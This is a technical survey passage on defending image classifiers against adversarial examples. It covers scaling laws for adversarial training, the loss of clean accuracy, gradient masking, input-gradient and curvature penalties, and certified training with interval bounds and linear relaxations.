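The last row comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who wanted to know whether more computing power would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

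N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

The fit showed that the previous record-holding network was too large for its training budget and was trained on too few images. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6%, nearly a point more than the earlier network with 267 million. Using more computation then produced the record of 73.7%.

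Setting that record took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By the rule of thumb that Bartoldson and colleagues use, training the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama took about 4 × 10²². Training a classifier to sort 32×32-pixel images into ten classes under attack therefore took at least a fortieth as much computation as training a general language model.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time. These are very long extrapolations, since the record run used about a billionth of that computation and the largest network in the fit was only about 50 times the size of the smallest. The 90% ceiling depends on the exact figures, but scale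 alone will not close the gap soon even if they are somewhat wrong.

To test the ceiling, three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, and got about 64% right on average. If they also labelled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

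The match may be a coincidence. The attack targeted the network, so 90.46% does not measure people's accuracy against an attack designed to fool them, and attacking a different network would have produced different images. The three people also scored only 25% better on the unattacked versions, so they must have mislabelled at least a tenth of those. Perhaps a third of their errors would have happened without any attack.

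Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the adversarial images "invalid", meaning that people could no longer reliably see the labelled class. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. At least at this resolution, attacks on a robust network sometimes change what a picture shows, even with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which is supposed to be too small to do so. A network could therefore reach perfect robust accuracy on this benchmark only by giving some images labels that people would call wrong.

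Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5% and the estimate for humans is 96.5%. The network's figure is too high because nobody checked for invalid images among the 7,371 it classified correctly.

### The best networks now

In April 2026, the 2024 network still had the highest best-known robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's activations, appeared to improve it, raising its accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.3%. An attack that used BPDA to get around the added operation then reduced this to 73.1%, slightly below the unmodified network's accuracy. The same thing happened with another CIFAR-10 network, which ended up two points less accurate with MeanSparse than without it.

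The highest AutoAttack figure on ImageNet also belongs to a MeanSparse network. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the network has 62.1% robust accuracy at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, and 78.8% clean accuracy. Its true robust accuracy is probably lower if MeanSparse behaves as it did on CIFAR-10.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports a higher accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet. Its network has a billion parameters and was trained on a billion images, while 29 of the 30 ImageNet networks in Bunzel's comparison used no additional training data. Extra scale and data therefore seem to help as much on ImageNet as they did on CIFAR-10.

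The newest network in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, so we can learn little from the leaderboard about current large models. Vision-language models, which usually combine an existing image encoder such as CLIP with a language model, are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, describe attacks that build an adversarial image against CLIP and transfer it to larger vision-language models with a high success rate. Adversarial training of the encoder is an obvious defence, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest that it may require a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues cite several researchers who doubt that making such large models robust is practical.

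### Is the loss of clean accuracy inherent?

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean accuracy without the same network's accuracy after ordinary training. Bunzel calculated the difference for 184 networks on RobustBench. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For about half of the networks, he had to use the published accuracy of a similar architecture as the baseline. With exact matches only, the averages were 7.9, 8.5 and 14.0.

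He also compares them with the best ordinary classifiers of any kind, which gives a loss of 12 points on CIFAR-10. That is useful to someone choosing a product, but it mixes the cost of robustness with the cost of an older architecture. (The largest loss he reports, 55 points, does not come from adversarial training at all. It matches a network on the leaderboard that its designers trained for certification.)

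Zhang and colleagues use an example to argue that some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their true class alternates every ε. A classifier that learns this pattern perfectly has 100% clean accuracy, but every point is within ε of the other class, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that always predicts the same class scores 50% on both.

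In this example the attacker changes the point's true class, and a robust classifier must ignore that change. The argument therefore applies to photographs only if the perturbation budget is large enough to turn one class into another. The invalid images suggest that this can happen on CIFAR-10. Even then, clean accuracy has to fall only if similar images also occur naturally with the other label.

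The benchmark's history suggests that much of the loss in clean accuracy was due to a lack of data. In 2020, extra photographs raised robust accuracy by almost nine points and clean accuracy by six. The current record holder has a clean accuracy of 93.7%, only about a point below the ordinarily trained WRN-28-10 on the same leaderboard. The WRN-28-10 is smaller and was trained without generated images, so the gap caused by adversarial training is probably wider. A fair comparison would use an ordinarily trained network of the same size as the record holder, trained on the same 300 million images.

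Other researchers try to recover clean accuracy more directly. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses an ordinary network to label extra images, then trains a robust network on them with the TRADES penalty. MixedNUTS combines the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. On CIFAR-10, it reaches 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy, compared with 93.3% and 70.7% for a similar robust network alone. It therefore gains about two points of clean accuracy and loses one point of robust accuracy, a better trade-off than TRADES gives at its higher weights.

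With a fixed network and dataset, there is clearly a trade-off. How much of it would remain with unlimited data is still unknown.

### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects best against the kind of perturbation used in training. The networks of Mądry and colleagues were at least as accurate at budgets smaller than the training budget as they were at the training budget itself, but on MNIST their accuracy fell sharply when the attacker's budget was slightly larger. A change of norm also weakens the defence, as the DiffPure experiments showed for a network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

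Larger and better-designed networks narrow this gap. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the layer that cuts an image into patches with a few convolutions and adjusted the training scheme. These changes improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, and even more so to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which the network had not been trained against. Wang reports that the billion-parameter network beat the best earlier ℓ∞-trained networks by about 14% under ℓ2 attacks and 13% under ℓ1 attacks.

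### Why adaptive attacks have done less damage here

The min-max objective can look like a guarantee, because a small worst-case loss would mean that no allowed perturbation fools the network. But PGD finds only some high-loss perturbation, and possibly not the worst one. Adversarial training therefore proves nothing by itself, and its robust accuracy remains an upper estimate. (Adversarially trained smoothed classifiers do have a certificate, but it comes from the smoothing.)

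Still, the estimates have held up unusually well. The only two defences without obfuscated gradients in the 2018 audit both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues measured an accuracy of 45.8%, and after years of better attacks the figure on RobustBench is 44.0%. For TRADES, increasing PGD from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy from 56.6% to 56.4%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 53.1%. On CIFAR-100, the newer attack MALT lowered the accuracy of the leading network on RobustBench from 42.67% to 42.66%. Many of the noise defences lost tens of percentage points in similar tests.

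One reason is that the deployed network has no added component to obstruct an attack. It is deterministic and differentiable, so PGD and AutoAttack get accurate gradients without adaptation. MeanSparse shows that adding even a small operation after training can change this.

The attack used in training also makes gradient masking harder to learn. A network can defeat a single-step attack by bending the loss at one point. To defeat ten steps from a new random start each time, it would have to make the gradient misleading almost everywhere within the perturbation budget, and becoming more robust may be the easier way to lower the training loss. The results of Mądry and colleagues fit this explanation. Their network's accuracy fell from 56.1% under one step to 50.0% under seven and 45.8% under twenty, and attacks transferred from a separately trained copy were weaker than all three. Gradient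 masking often disturbs this order.

Adversarial training does not always provide this protection, however. Several variants from 2019 changed the training attack and reported clean accuracies of 90% or more, but their accuracy under AutoAttack is only 29% to 37%. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes work by Li and co-authors showing that TRADES itself can produce gradient masking with some settings. A developer who changes the training attack, or even its weight, therefore has to test the resulting network from scratch.

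## Input-gradient penalties and their link to noise and adversarial training

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into finding the perturbation that raises the loss most. If the loss were linear within the perturbation budget, this search would be unnecessary, because the input gradient would determine the largest possible increase. Gradient regularisation uses this linear approximation and adds the size of the input gradient to the training loss. A similar calculation for random perturbations gives the penalty that noise training applies.

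### Two expansions of the loss

Let ℓ(x) be the loss on an image x with its true label. For a small change δ,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where ∇ℓ(x) is the input gradient and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the colour values.

Suppose first that the change is Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ. The linear term averages to zero, because positive and negative noise values are equally likely. In the quadratic term, products of two different noise values also average to zero, while each squared value averages σ². This leaves

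E[ℓ(x + η)] ≈ ℓ(x) + (σ²/2) · tr(H).

The trace tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives, one for each colour value. Noise training therefore penalises curvature. (The same calculation, applied to the weights, explained why the learned noise in PNI shrinks towards zero in ordinary training.)

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that for squared error this is mainly a penalty on slope. If a network has one output f(x) and the target is y, the loss is ½(f − y)², and differentiating it twice gives

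tr(H) = ‖∇f‖² + (f − y) · tr(∇²f).

At the best fit, f is almost equal to the average target for that input, so the second term averages out and leaves (σ²/2)‖∇f‖². With several outputs, the penalty adds up the squares of all entries in the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value. (Bishop's formula has an extra factor of ½ on the second term, which makes no difference once the term drops out.)

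Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead. With two classes, and ignoring the curvature of the score itself, the trace is

p(1 − p) · ‖∇s‖²,

where s is the correct class's lead in score and p its predicted probability. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p = 0.99. Light noise therefore puts 25 times less pressure on an image that the network classifies confidently, even if the score is equally steep there.

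*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts et al., 2020) extends the calculation to noise in the activations. Each noisy layer adds a penalty of the same form, but with the Jacobian from that layer to the output. In six-layer networks, this penalty was larger than all the neglected terms together for the first 100 steps of training. Networks trained with this penalty in place of noise also had nearly the same test loss on SVHN as networks trained with noise. These experiments concern accuracy on ordinary data, not resistance to attacks.

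An attacker chooses δ instead of drawing it at random. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker raises the linear term most by moving every colour value by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. Each value then adds ε times the size of its derivative, so

max ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁,

where the ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. For small budgets, adversarial training is therefore roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, the penalty is ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.

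Noise training is closely related to a penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient. If the labels occur with the probabilities that the network predicts, the average of ‖∇ℓ‖² over those labels equals the average of tr(H), so the two penalties agree. They can differ in a dataset where each photograph has one fixed label.

### Where the expansions fail

The noise formula is accurate only if the loss is roughly quadratic across the range of noisy images. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 14, and few networks are likely to have a roughly quadratic loss over that distance. The formula therefore describes light noise in training better than the heavy noise of randomised smoothing. It also misses some of the curvature in networks that use ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The slope of such a network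 changes only at kinks, and the second derivative at a single point does not account for the kinks that noise can push an image across.

The formula for the worst perturbation fails when the gradient changes within the budget. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, add an error term ω(ε), the most by which the true loss can exceed its linear prediction:

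ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + ω(ε).

A network is robust at x if the right-hand side stays below the loss at which the label changes. This requires a small gradient, a small error term and a starting loss well below that threshold. A defender could shrink the gradient by making all the class probabilities nearly equal, but that would also bring the loss close to the threshold and leave the network no safer.

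Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derive bounds that make the role of curvature clearer. Suppose the loss has to rise by c before the label changes, the input gradient has length g, and the largest curvature in any direction is ν. If the loss is quadratic and the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature, the shortest successful attack has ℓ2 length

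(√(g² + 2νc) − g) / ν.

If c = 1 and g = 1, the attacker needs a change of length 1 when there is almost no curvature, but only 0.5 when the curvature ν is 4. If training reduces the gradient to zero and leaves the curvature at 4, the required length rises only to 0.71. A gradient attack starting exactly at the image would have no direction to follow, so the network could look far more robust than it is.

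### A linear score with 3,072 weights

A linear score has no curvature, so the effects of noise and attack can be calculated exactly. Let the score be the sum of all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, each with weight 1. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 changes the score by a random amount with standard deviation

0.25 × √3072 = 13.9.

An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 in the same direction changes it by

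3072 × 8/255 = 96.4.

The attack moves the score about seven times as far as one standard deviation of the score change caused by noise, even though the noise changes a typical colour value much more than the attack does. Noise would push the score that far in the harmful direction only about once in 600 billion draws. The noise would need a σ of 1.74, well beyond the full colour range, for one standard deviation of the score change to match the attack.

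The ratio depends on how the weights are spread. For a general weight vector w, it is

ε‖w‖₁ / (σ‖w‖₂).

If only one colour value has any weight, the attack moves the score by an eighth of a standard deviation of the noise. The noise penalty depends only on ‖w‖₂, so it is the same for one large weight as for 3,072 equal small weights with the same norm. The attack can move the score 55 times as far in the second case.

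Training with tolerable noise therefore makes a network ignore changes that largely cancel out, while an ℓ∞ attacker makes changes that add up. Noise also shrinks the weights, which helps, but the effect is weak and does not discourage the network from spreading its sensitivity over many pixels. This fits the failure of the noise-based regulariser in the TRADES experiments. Noise is a better defence against ℓ2 attacks, because an ℓ2 change of length 0.5 moves the linear score by two standard deviations at σ = 0.25, however many pixels the image has.

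### Penalising the gradient directly

Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, penalised sensitivity to the input long before anyone used such a penalty to defend against attacks. They wanted small changes in the input not to change the output, so that a network would perform better on new data. Double backpropagation first computes the input gradient with a backward pass. It then differentiates the size of that gradient with respect to the weights, which requires backpropagating through the first backward pass.

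Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used this method as a defence, with the training loss

ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂².

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a dataset of letters in different fonts. The networks resisted adversarial examples transferred from other networks well, often better than networks trained on single-step adversarial examples did. But they observe that their networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks". They chose λ for its performance against transferred examples, and their accuracy tests used only single-step attacks, so the results give little evidence of white-box robustness.

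Their experiments also clearly show gradient masking in a different defence, defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened class probabilities of the first. On MNIST and notMNIST, the distilled networks' gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so the single-step attack left the images unchanged. However, the distilled networks misclassified images perturbed using another network.

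Training with a gradient penalty can also shrink the loss gradient without making the network more robust. With two classes, the gradient's length is (1 − p)‖∇s‖, where p is the probability given to the correct class and s is that class's score minus the other's. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the gradient ten times smaller, even if the steepness of s doesn't change. On images that the network gets wrong, greater confidence makes the gradient larger, so inflating the scores does not always reduce the penalty.

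Jacobian regularisation avoids this by penalising the derivatives of the class scores, which do not shrink as confidence rises. It is the penalty that Bishop derived for noise and squared error, applied without the noise. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 on ImageNet. A faster way is to differentiate a random combination of the class scores, since the squared length of the resulting gradient is proportional to the full penalty on average.

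Finlay and Oberman replace double backpropagation with finite differences. They find the direction d in which the loss rises, take a short step h along it and penalise

((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)².

Training treats d as fixed, so two ordinary backward passes are enough. On CIFAR-10 networks, this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. Finlay and Oberman also argue that the finite step indirectly controls ω, because the penalty includes any curvature between the two points. But their step has an ℓ2 length of 0.01, while an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74. If both use the same colour scale, the step spans less than a hundredth of the distance the attacker can cover.

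### Penalising curvature and departures from linearity

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss. To find out whether this causes the robustness, they built a method, CURE, that reduces curvature directly. It penalises the change in the input gradient over a short step:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² / h².

Averaged over random Gaussian directions z, this estimates the sum of the squared curvatures in all directions. Only a few of the 3,072 directions have large curvature, so CURE concentrates on those. The gradient is a good guide to them. Its average alignment with the direction of largest curvature (where 1 is perfect alignment) was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

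Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead penalise the largest departure from linearity anywhere in the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|, over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Qin and colleagues train with the loss ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|, where δ is the perturbation at which the linear prediction of the loss is least accurate. The last two terms correspond to curvature and slope, the two sources of risk in Finlay and Oberman's inequality. Finding δ requires a search by gradient steps, as in adversarial training, so the method lies between gradient regularisation and adversarial training. But the search can be much shorter. On ImageNet they used two steps, compared with 30 for adversarial training.

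The shorter search works because this penalty discourages the jagged loss that makes weak attacks fail. When Qin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially with only one or two PGD steps, γ was around 10 and accuracy fell to 0.0% under their strongest attack. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. Training with the linearity penalty reached 44.5% with only two search steps, even without the slope term.

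### Results under stronger attacks

The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The last column gives the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network in the same test. The multi-targeted attack targets each wrong class in turn and succeeds if any attempt works.

| Method | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
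| Finite differences, squared ℓ1 penalty | Best of four attacks | 91.0 | 41.3 | 54.0 |
| CURE, original test | 20-step PGD | 83.1 | 41.4 | 45.8 |
| CURE, published network re-tested | Multi-targeted | 80.8 | 37.6 | 44.5 |
| CURE, rebuilt by Qin and colleagues | Multi-targeted | 84.3 | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| Local linearity | Multi-targeted | 86.8 | 51.1 | 48.8 |

These penalties provide substantial robustness, but all except local linearity fall short of adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman describe their shortfall as about 5%, but in their results it is 12.7 points at this budget. At 2/255 it is only 1.7 points, as expected, because the linear approximation gets worse with distance. Their network had much better clean accuracy than the adversarially trained one (91.0% against 83.7%) and took 5.2 hours to train instead of 12.1.

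Finlay and Oberman tried to support the result with bounds calculated from estimates of ω. For the network in the table, the estimated bound on the error rate at 8/255 was 55.3%, but the attacks produced an error rate of 58.7%. They acknowledge that the estimates fail on some images, so the bounds are not certificates.

The multi-targeted attack seems nearly as strong as AutoAttack. The published network of Mądry and colleagues was 44.5% accurate under it, compared with 44.0% under AutoAttack on RobustBench. The rebuilt adversarially trained network fell from 54.0% accuracy under a simpler untargeted attack to 48.8% under the multi-targeted one, while the local-linearity network lost only two points, which suggests some gradient masking in the adversarially trained network. Local linearity's lead on CIFAR-10 is still small. Under the multi-targeted attack, a larger local-linearity network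 reached 52.8%, compared with 52.6% for the published TRADES network.

On ImageNet at 4/255, local linearity regularisation had 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 72.7% compared with 69.2%. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on 128 Google TPU v3 cores. Qin and colleagues evaluated only 1,000 images and left out the multi-targeted attack, which would have had to target up to 1,000 classes per image. At 16/255, the method had no advantage, with 6.1% robust accuracy and 51.2% clean accuracy.

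### Natural images and smooth activations

None of these results showed that a plain gradient penalty, with no search for perturbations, could rival adversarial training on ImageNet. Finlay and Oberman's ImageNet network misclassified 96% of images at 8/255 even when they counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the top five. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came much closer by applying the penalty to a Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image network. They used the ℓ1 norm that the expansion calls for, computed only on natural (unperturbed) images:

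0.8 · ℓ(x) + 1.2 · ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, with ε = 4/255.

The penalty's weight relative to the ordinary loss is 1.5 times what it is in the expansion. To a first approximation, this corresponds to adversarial training with a budget of 6/255.

The table compares this network with one trained against 3-step PGD at 4/255. Both started from the same kind of pretrained network. Robust accuracies are percentages measured under AutoAttack.

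| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, 3 steps | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 | 2.94 |

The penalty therefore achieves 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation, because each update takes the equivalent of five passes through the network, compared with eight for 3-step adversarial training. Single-step adversarial training would need only four, but it collapsed in the same set-up. At one point that network was 52% accurate under the single-step attack and 9.8% under 100-step PGD. Increasing the penalty's weight raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76%.

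The activation function accounts for much of the difference from earlier work. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained versions of a ResNet-50 that differed only in this function. GELU and SiLU are smooth alternatives to ReLU. Accuracies are again percentages under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, robust | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
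| ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 | 31.6 |
| GELU | 60.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| SiLU | 61.8 | 30.6 | 33.4 |

Reducing the gradient penalty requires calculating how a change in the weights would affect the slope. In a ReLU network, part of that effect comes from moving the kinks, which double backpropagation misses because ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kinks. Adversarial training uses only first derivatives, so the choice of activation matters much less. Gradient penalties can work with ReLU, however. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks were moderately robust on CIFAR-10, perhaps because they were trained using finite differences or because the dataset is easier. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training failed without an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate, and the lack of these may have hampered earlier attempts.

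The robustness does not appear to come from gradient masking. Doubling the number of iterations in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks lowered it by 0.08. Adversarial examples transferred from the adversarially trained network were weaker than a direct PGD attack, leaving 63.6% accuracy compared with 54%. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the budget grew. AutoAttack is a more reliable test of a deterministic network like this one than of most noise defences.

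On CIFAR-10, the same penalty gave 39.6% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 42.1% for 3-step adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was almost eight points higher. But the adversarial training baseline is weak, since two adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks in the noise injection tests kept 48% to 50% accuracy under comparable attacks.

The remaining gap on ImageNet fits the expansion's known weakness. On natural images, the gradient-penalised and adversarially trained networks had nearly the same average gradient length and curvature. But along the path of an attack, the curvature and loss of the gradient-penalised network rose faster. The penalty flattens the loss at each training image but does not guarantee that it stays flat across the whole perturbation budget.

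Another penalty from the same study encourages the gradient to line up with the edges in the image, regardless of the gradient's size. It gave 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take as evidence that image-like gradients cause robustness. However, one of their variants matched only the gradient's absolute value to the edges, and the resulting network was not robust. Training achieved the match, but the gradient's sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel. Smoothness may therefore matter more than resemblance to the image.

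They also tried computing the gradient penalty away from the natural images. Ten more epochs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4/255 added to the images raised robust accuracy from 51.7% to 52.0%. Fine-tuning the adversarially trained network with the penalty on adversarial images raised its accuracy from 56.1% to 56.5%. The extra training alone might explain either gain. The linear example suggests why such light noise adds so little. With 150,528 colour values, an attack of 4/255 can shift an evenly weighted score by 388 times the standard deviation that the noise produces in it, so training on the noisy images gives almost no information about the loss where the attack ends.

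## Deterministic certificates: interval bounds and Lipschitz networks

Gradient penalties flatten the loss at the training images but give no guarantee for a new image. Deterministic certification bounds how far a network's scores can move under any change within the budget, then checks that the correct class still scores highest. One method passes a whole box of possible inputs through the network, which suits ℓ∞ budgets. Another bounds how much the network can amplify any change to its input, which works best for ℓ2 budgets.

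### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates an interval for every value in the network. At the input, each colour value can lie anywhere within ε of its original. IBP then calculates each layer's output intervals from its input intervals.

Suppose the inputs to a linear layer Wx + b have intervals with centres c and radii r, where a radius is half an interval's width. The outputs have

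centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives this rule for the first layer. (It calls the second expression the edge length of the new box, but it is half of that.) The minus signs do not affect the radius because an attacker can push each input in whichever direction does more harm. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so an interval from l to u simply becomes one from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

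For a unit that computes x₁ − x₂ at the point (0.6, 0.2), with ε = 0.1, the output interval has centre 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the output lies between 0.2 and 0.6. An attacker can reach both ends with the inputs (0.5, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.1). If a positive output means class A, IBP has proved that no allowed change alters the label.

The bounds become loose when later layers combine values that depend on the same inputs, because IBP tracks the range of each value but not how the values vary together. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) in two separate units, then subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0. But each unit has the interval 0.2 to 0.6, so the last layer gets a centre of 0 and a radius of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and IBP returns −0.4 to 0.4. To reach −0.4, one unit would have to equal 0.2 while the other equals 0.6, which is impossible because both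 compute the same function of the same inputs.

Interval bounds get looser with depth. A layer that rotates a pair of values by 45 degrees multiplies their interval radii by √2 if the radii are equal. Rotating the pair back multiplies the radii by √2 again, so the intervals end up twice as wide even though the output equals the input. After 20 layers that alternate these rotations, the intervals are about a thousand times too wide.

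### Linear relaxations and complete verifiers

Linear relaxations, such as the widely used CROWN, bound each unit between two straight lines instead of two numbers, which preserves some information about how values move together. When a ReLU's input z is certain to be positive, the unit returns z, so the twin units above cancel to exactly 0 in CROWN's bounds.

Raising ε to 0.25 makes the example harder. Now z ranges from −0.1 to 0.9, so the ReLU may be on its flat part or its sloping part. Over this range, the line 0.9z + 0.09 lies on or above the ReLU and the line z lies on or below it. The difference between the units is therefore at most

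(0.9z + 0.09) − z = 0.09 − 0.1z,

which is largest at z = −0.1, where it equals 0.1. By symmetry, the output lies between −0.1 and 0.1. IBP gives −0.9 to 0.9.

A complete verifier runs until it finds either a proof or an adversarial example. The usual method, branch and bound, splits the problem into one case where z is negative and one where it is positive. The ReLU is linear in each case, so in the example both cases give exactly 0. But the number of cases can double with every undecided ReLU, and the general problem is NP-complete. In practice, verifiers stop at a time limit. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) allows 600 seconds per image.

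That is rarely enough for an adversarially trained network. One of De Palma's seven-layer networks kept 73.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 2/255, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The network's true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

### Training on the bounds

Certified training changes the network so that the bounds become useful. Let zᵢ be the lower bound on the correct class's lead over class i. Training then minimises

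log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−zᵢ)),

which is the cross-entropy loss in the worst case that the bounds allow. The PGD loss in adversarial training may underestimate the true worst case, but the loss on the bounds can only overestimate it.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that IBP's crude bounds were good enough for this purpose. The bounds can be very weak for an ordinary network, but training with a suitable loss and schedule adapts the network until they are tight. Developers usually start with ε at zero and raise it gradually. The network learns to avoid combinations like the twin units, which widen the intervals without helping classification, but it also loses some useful combinations, which lowers its clean accuracy.

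Training with tighter bounds has, surprisingly, tended to produce worse networks on CIFAR-10. CROWN-IBP, which combines IBP with tighter bounds, reaches 53.97% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 56.18% for IBP alone. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations. Jovanović and co-authors argue that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. Mao and co-authors found that training with IBP, unlike training with other relaxations, makes a network's bounds tighter.

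CROWN's choice of lower line can cause a discontinuity. In its standard form, CROWN uses the line 0 if most of the interval for z is negative and the line z if most of it is positive. If z ranges from −0.5 to 0.49, CROWN uses the line 0, so the lower bound on the ReLU's output is 0. If a small weight change moves the upper end to 0.51, CROWN switches to the line z and the bound drops to −0.5. The gradient does not reflect this jump. IBP's lower bound is 0 in both cases.

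The problem seems to be the optimisation rather than the tight bounds themselves. In De Palma's collection of published results, CROWN-IBP certifies more images than IBP on two larger datasets, TinyImageNet (22.14% against 19.82%) and ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels (8.73% against 6.13%). Balauca and co-authors (2025) made tight relaxations usable in training by smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise.

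The larger improvement came from loosening the requirement that the training loss be a true upper bound. SABR runs PGD to find an adversarial example, then propagates a small box around it instead of the whole budget. If the box would stick out of the budget, SABR shifts it back inside. MTL-IBP keeps the full box but mixes two losses:

(1 − α) · (loss at the adversarial example) + α · (IBP loss).

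MTL-IBP gives the IBP loss a weight of α, so α = 0 is adversarial training and α = 1 is IBP training. In De Palma's experiments on CIFAR-10, α is 0.004 at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even a weight of 0.004 can matter, because the IBP loss can be hundreds of times the adversarial loss when the intervals are wide. The radius of SABR's box is 1% of the perturbation radius at 2/255 and 70% at 8/255.

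Neither loss bounds the true worst case, but the certificates are still valid. They come from a complete verifier run after training, and its proof does not depend on how the weights were chosen.

### The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

De Palma's own method, CC-Dist, trains a student network on a loss much like MTL-IBP's while also teaching it to match the features of a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. The table gives the best published results De Palma collected for ℓ∞ budgets, in percent.

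| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 68.06 | 56.18 | 48.94 | 34.97 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 53.97 | 48.25 | 32.59 |
| SABR | 79.89 | 63.28 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
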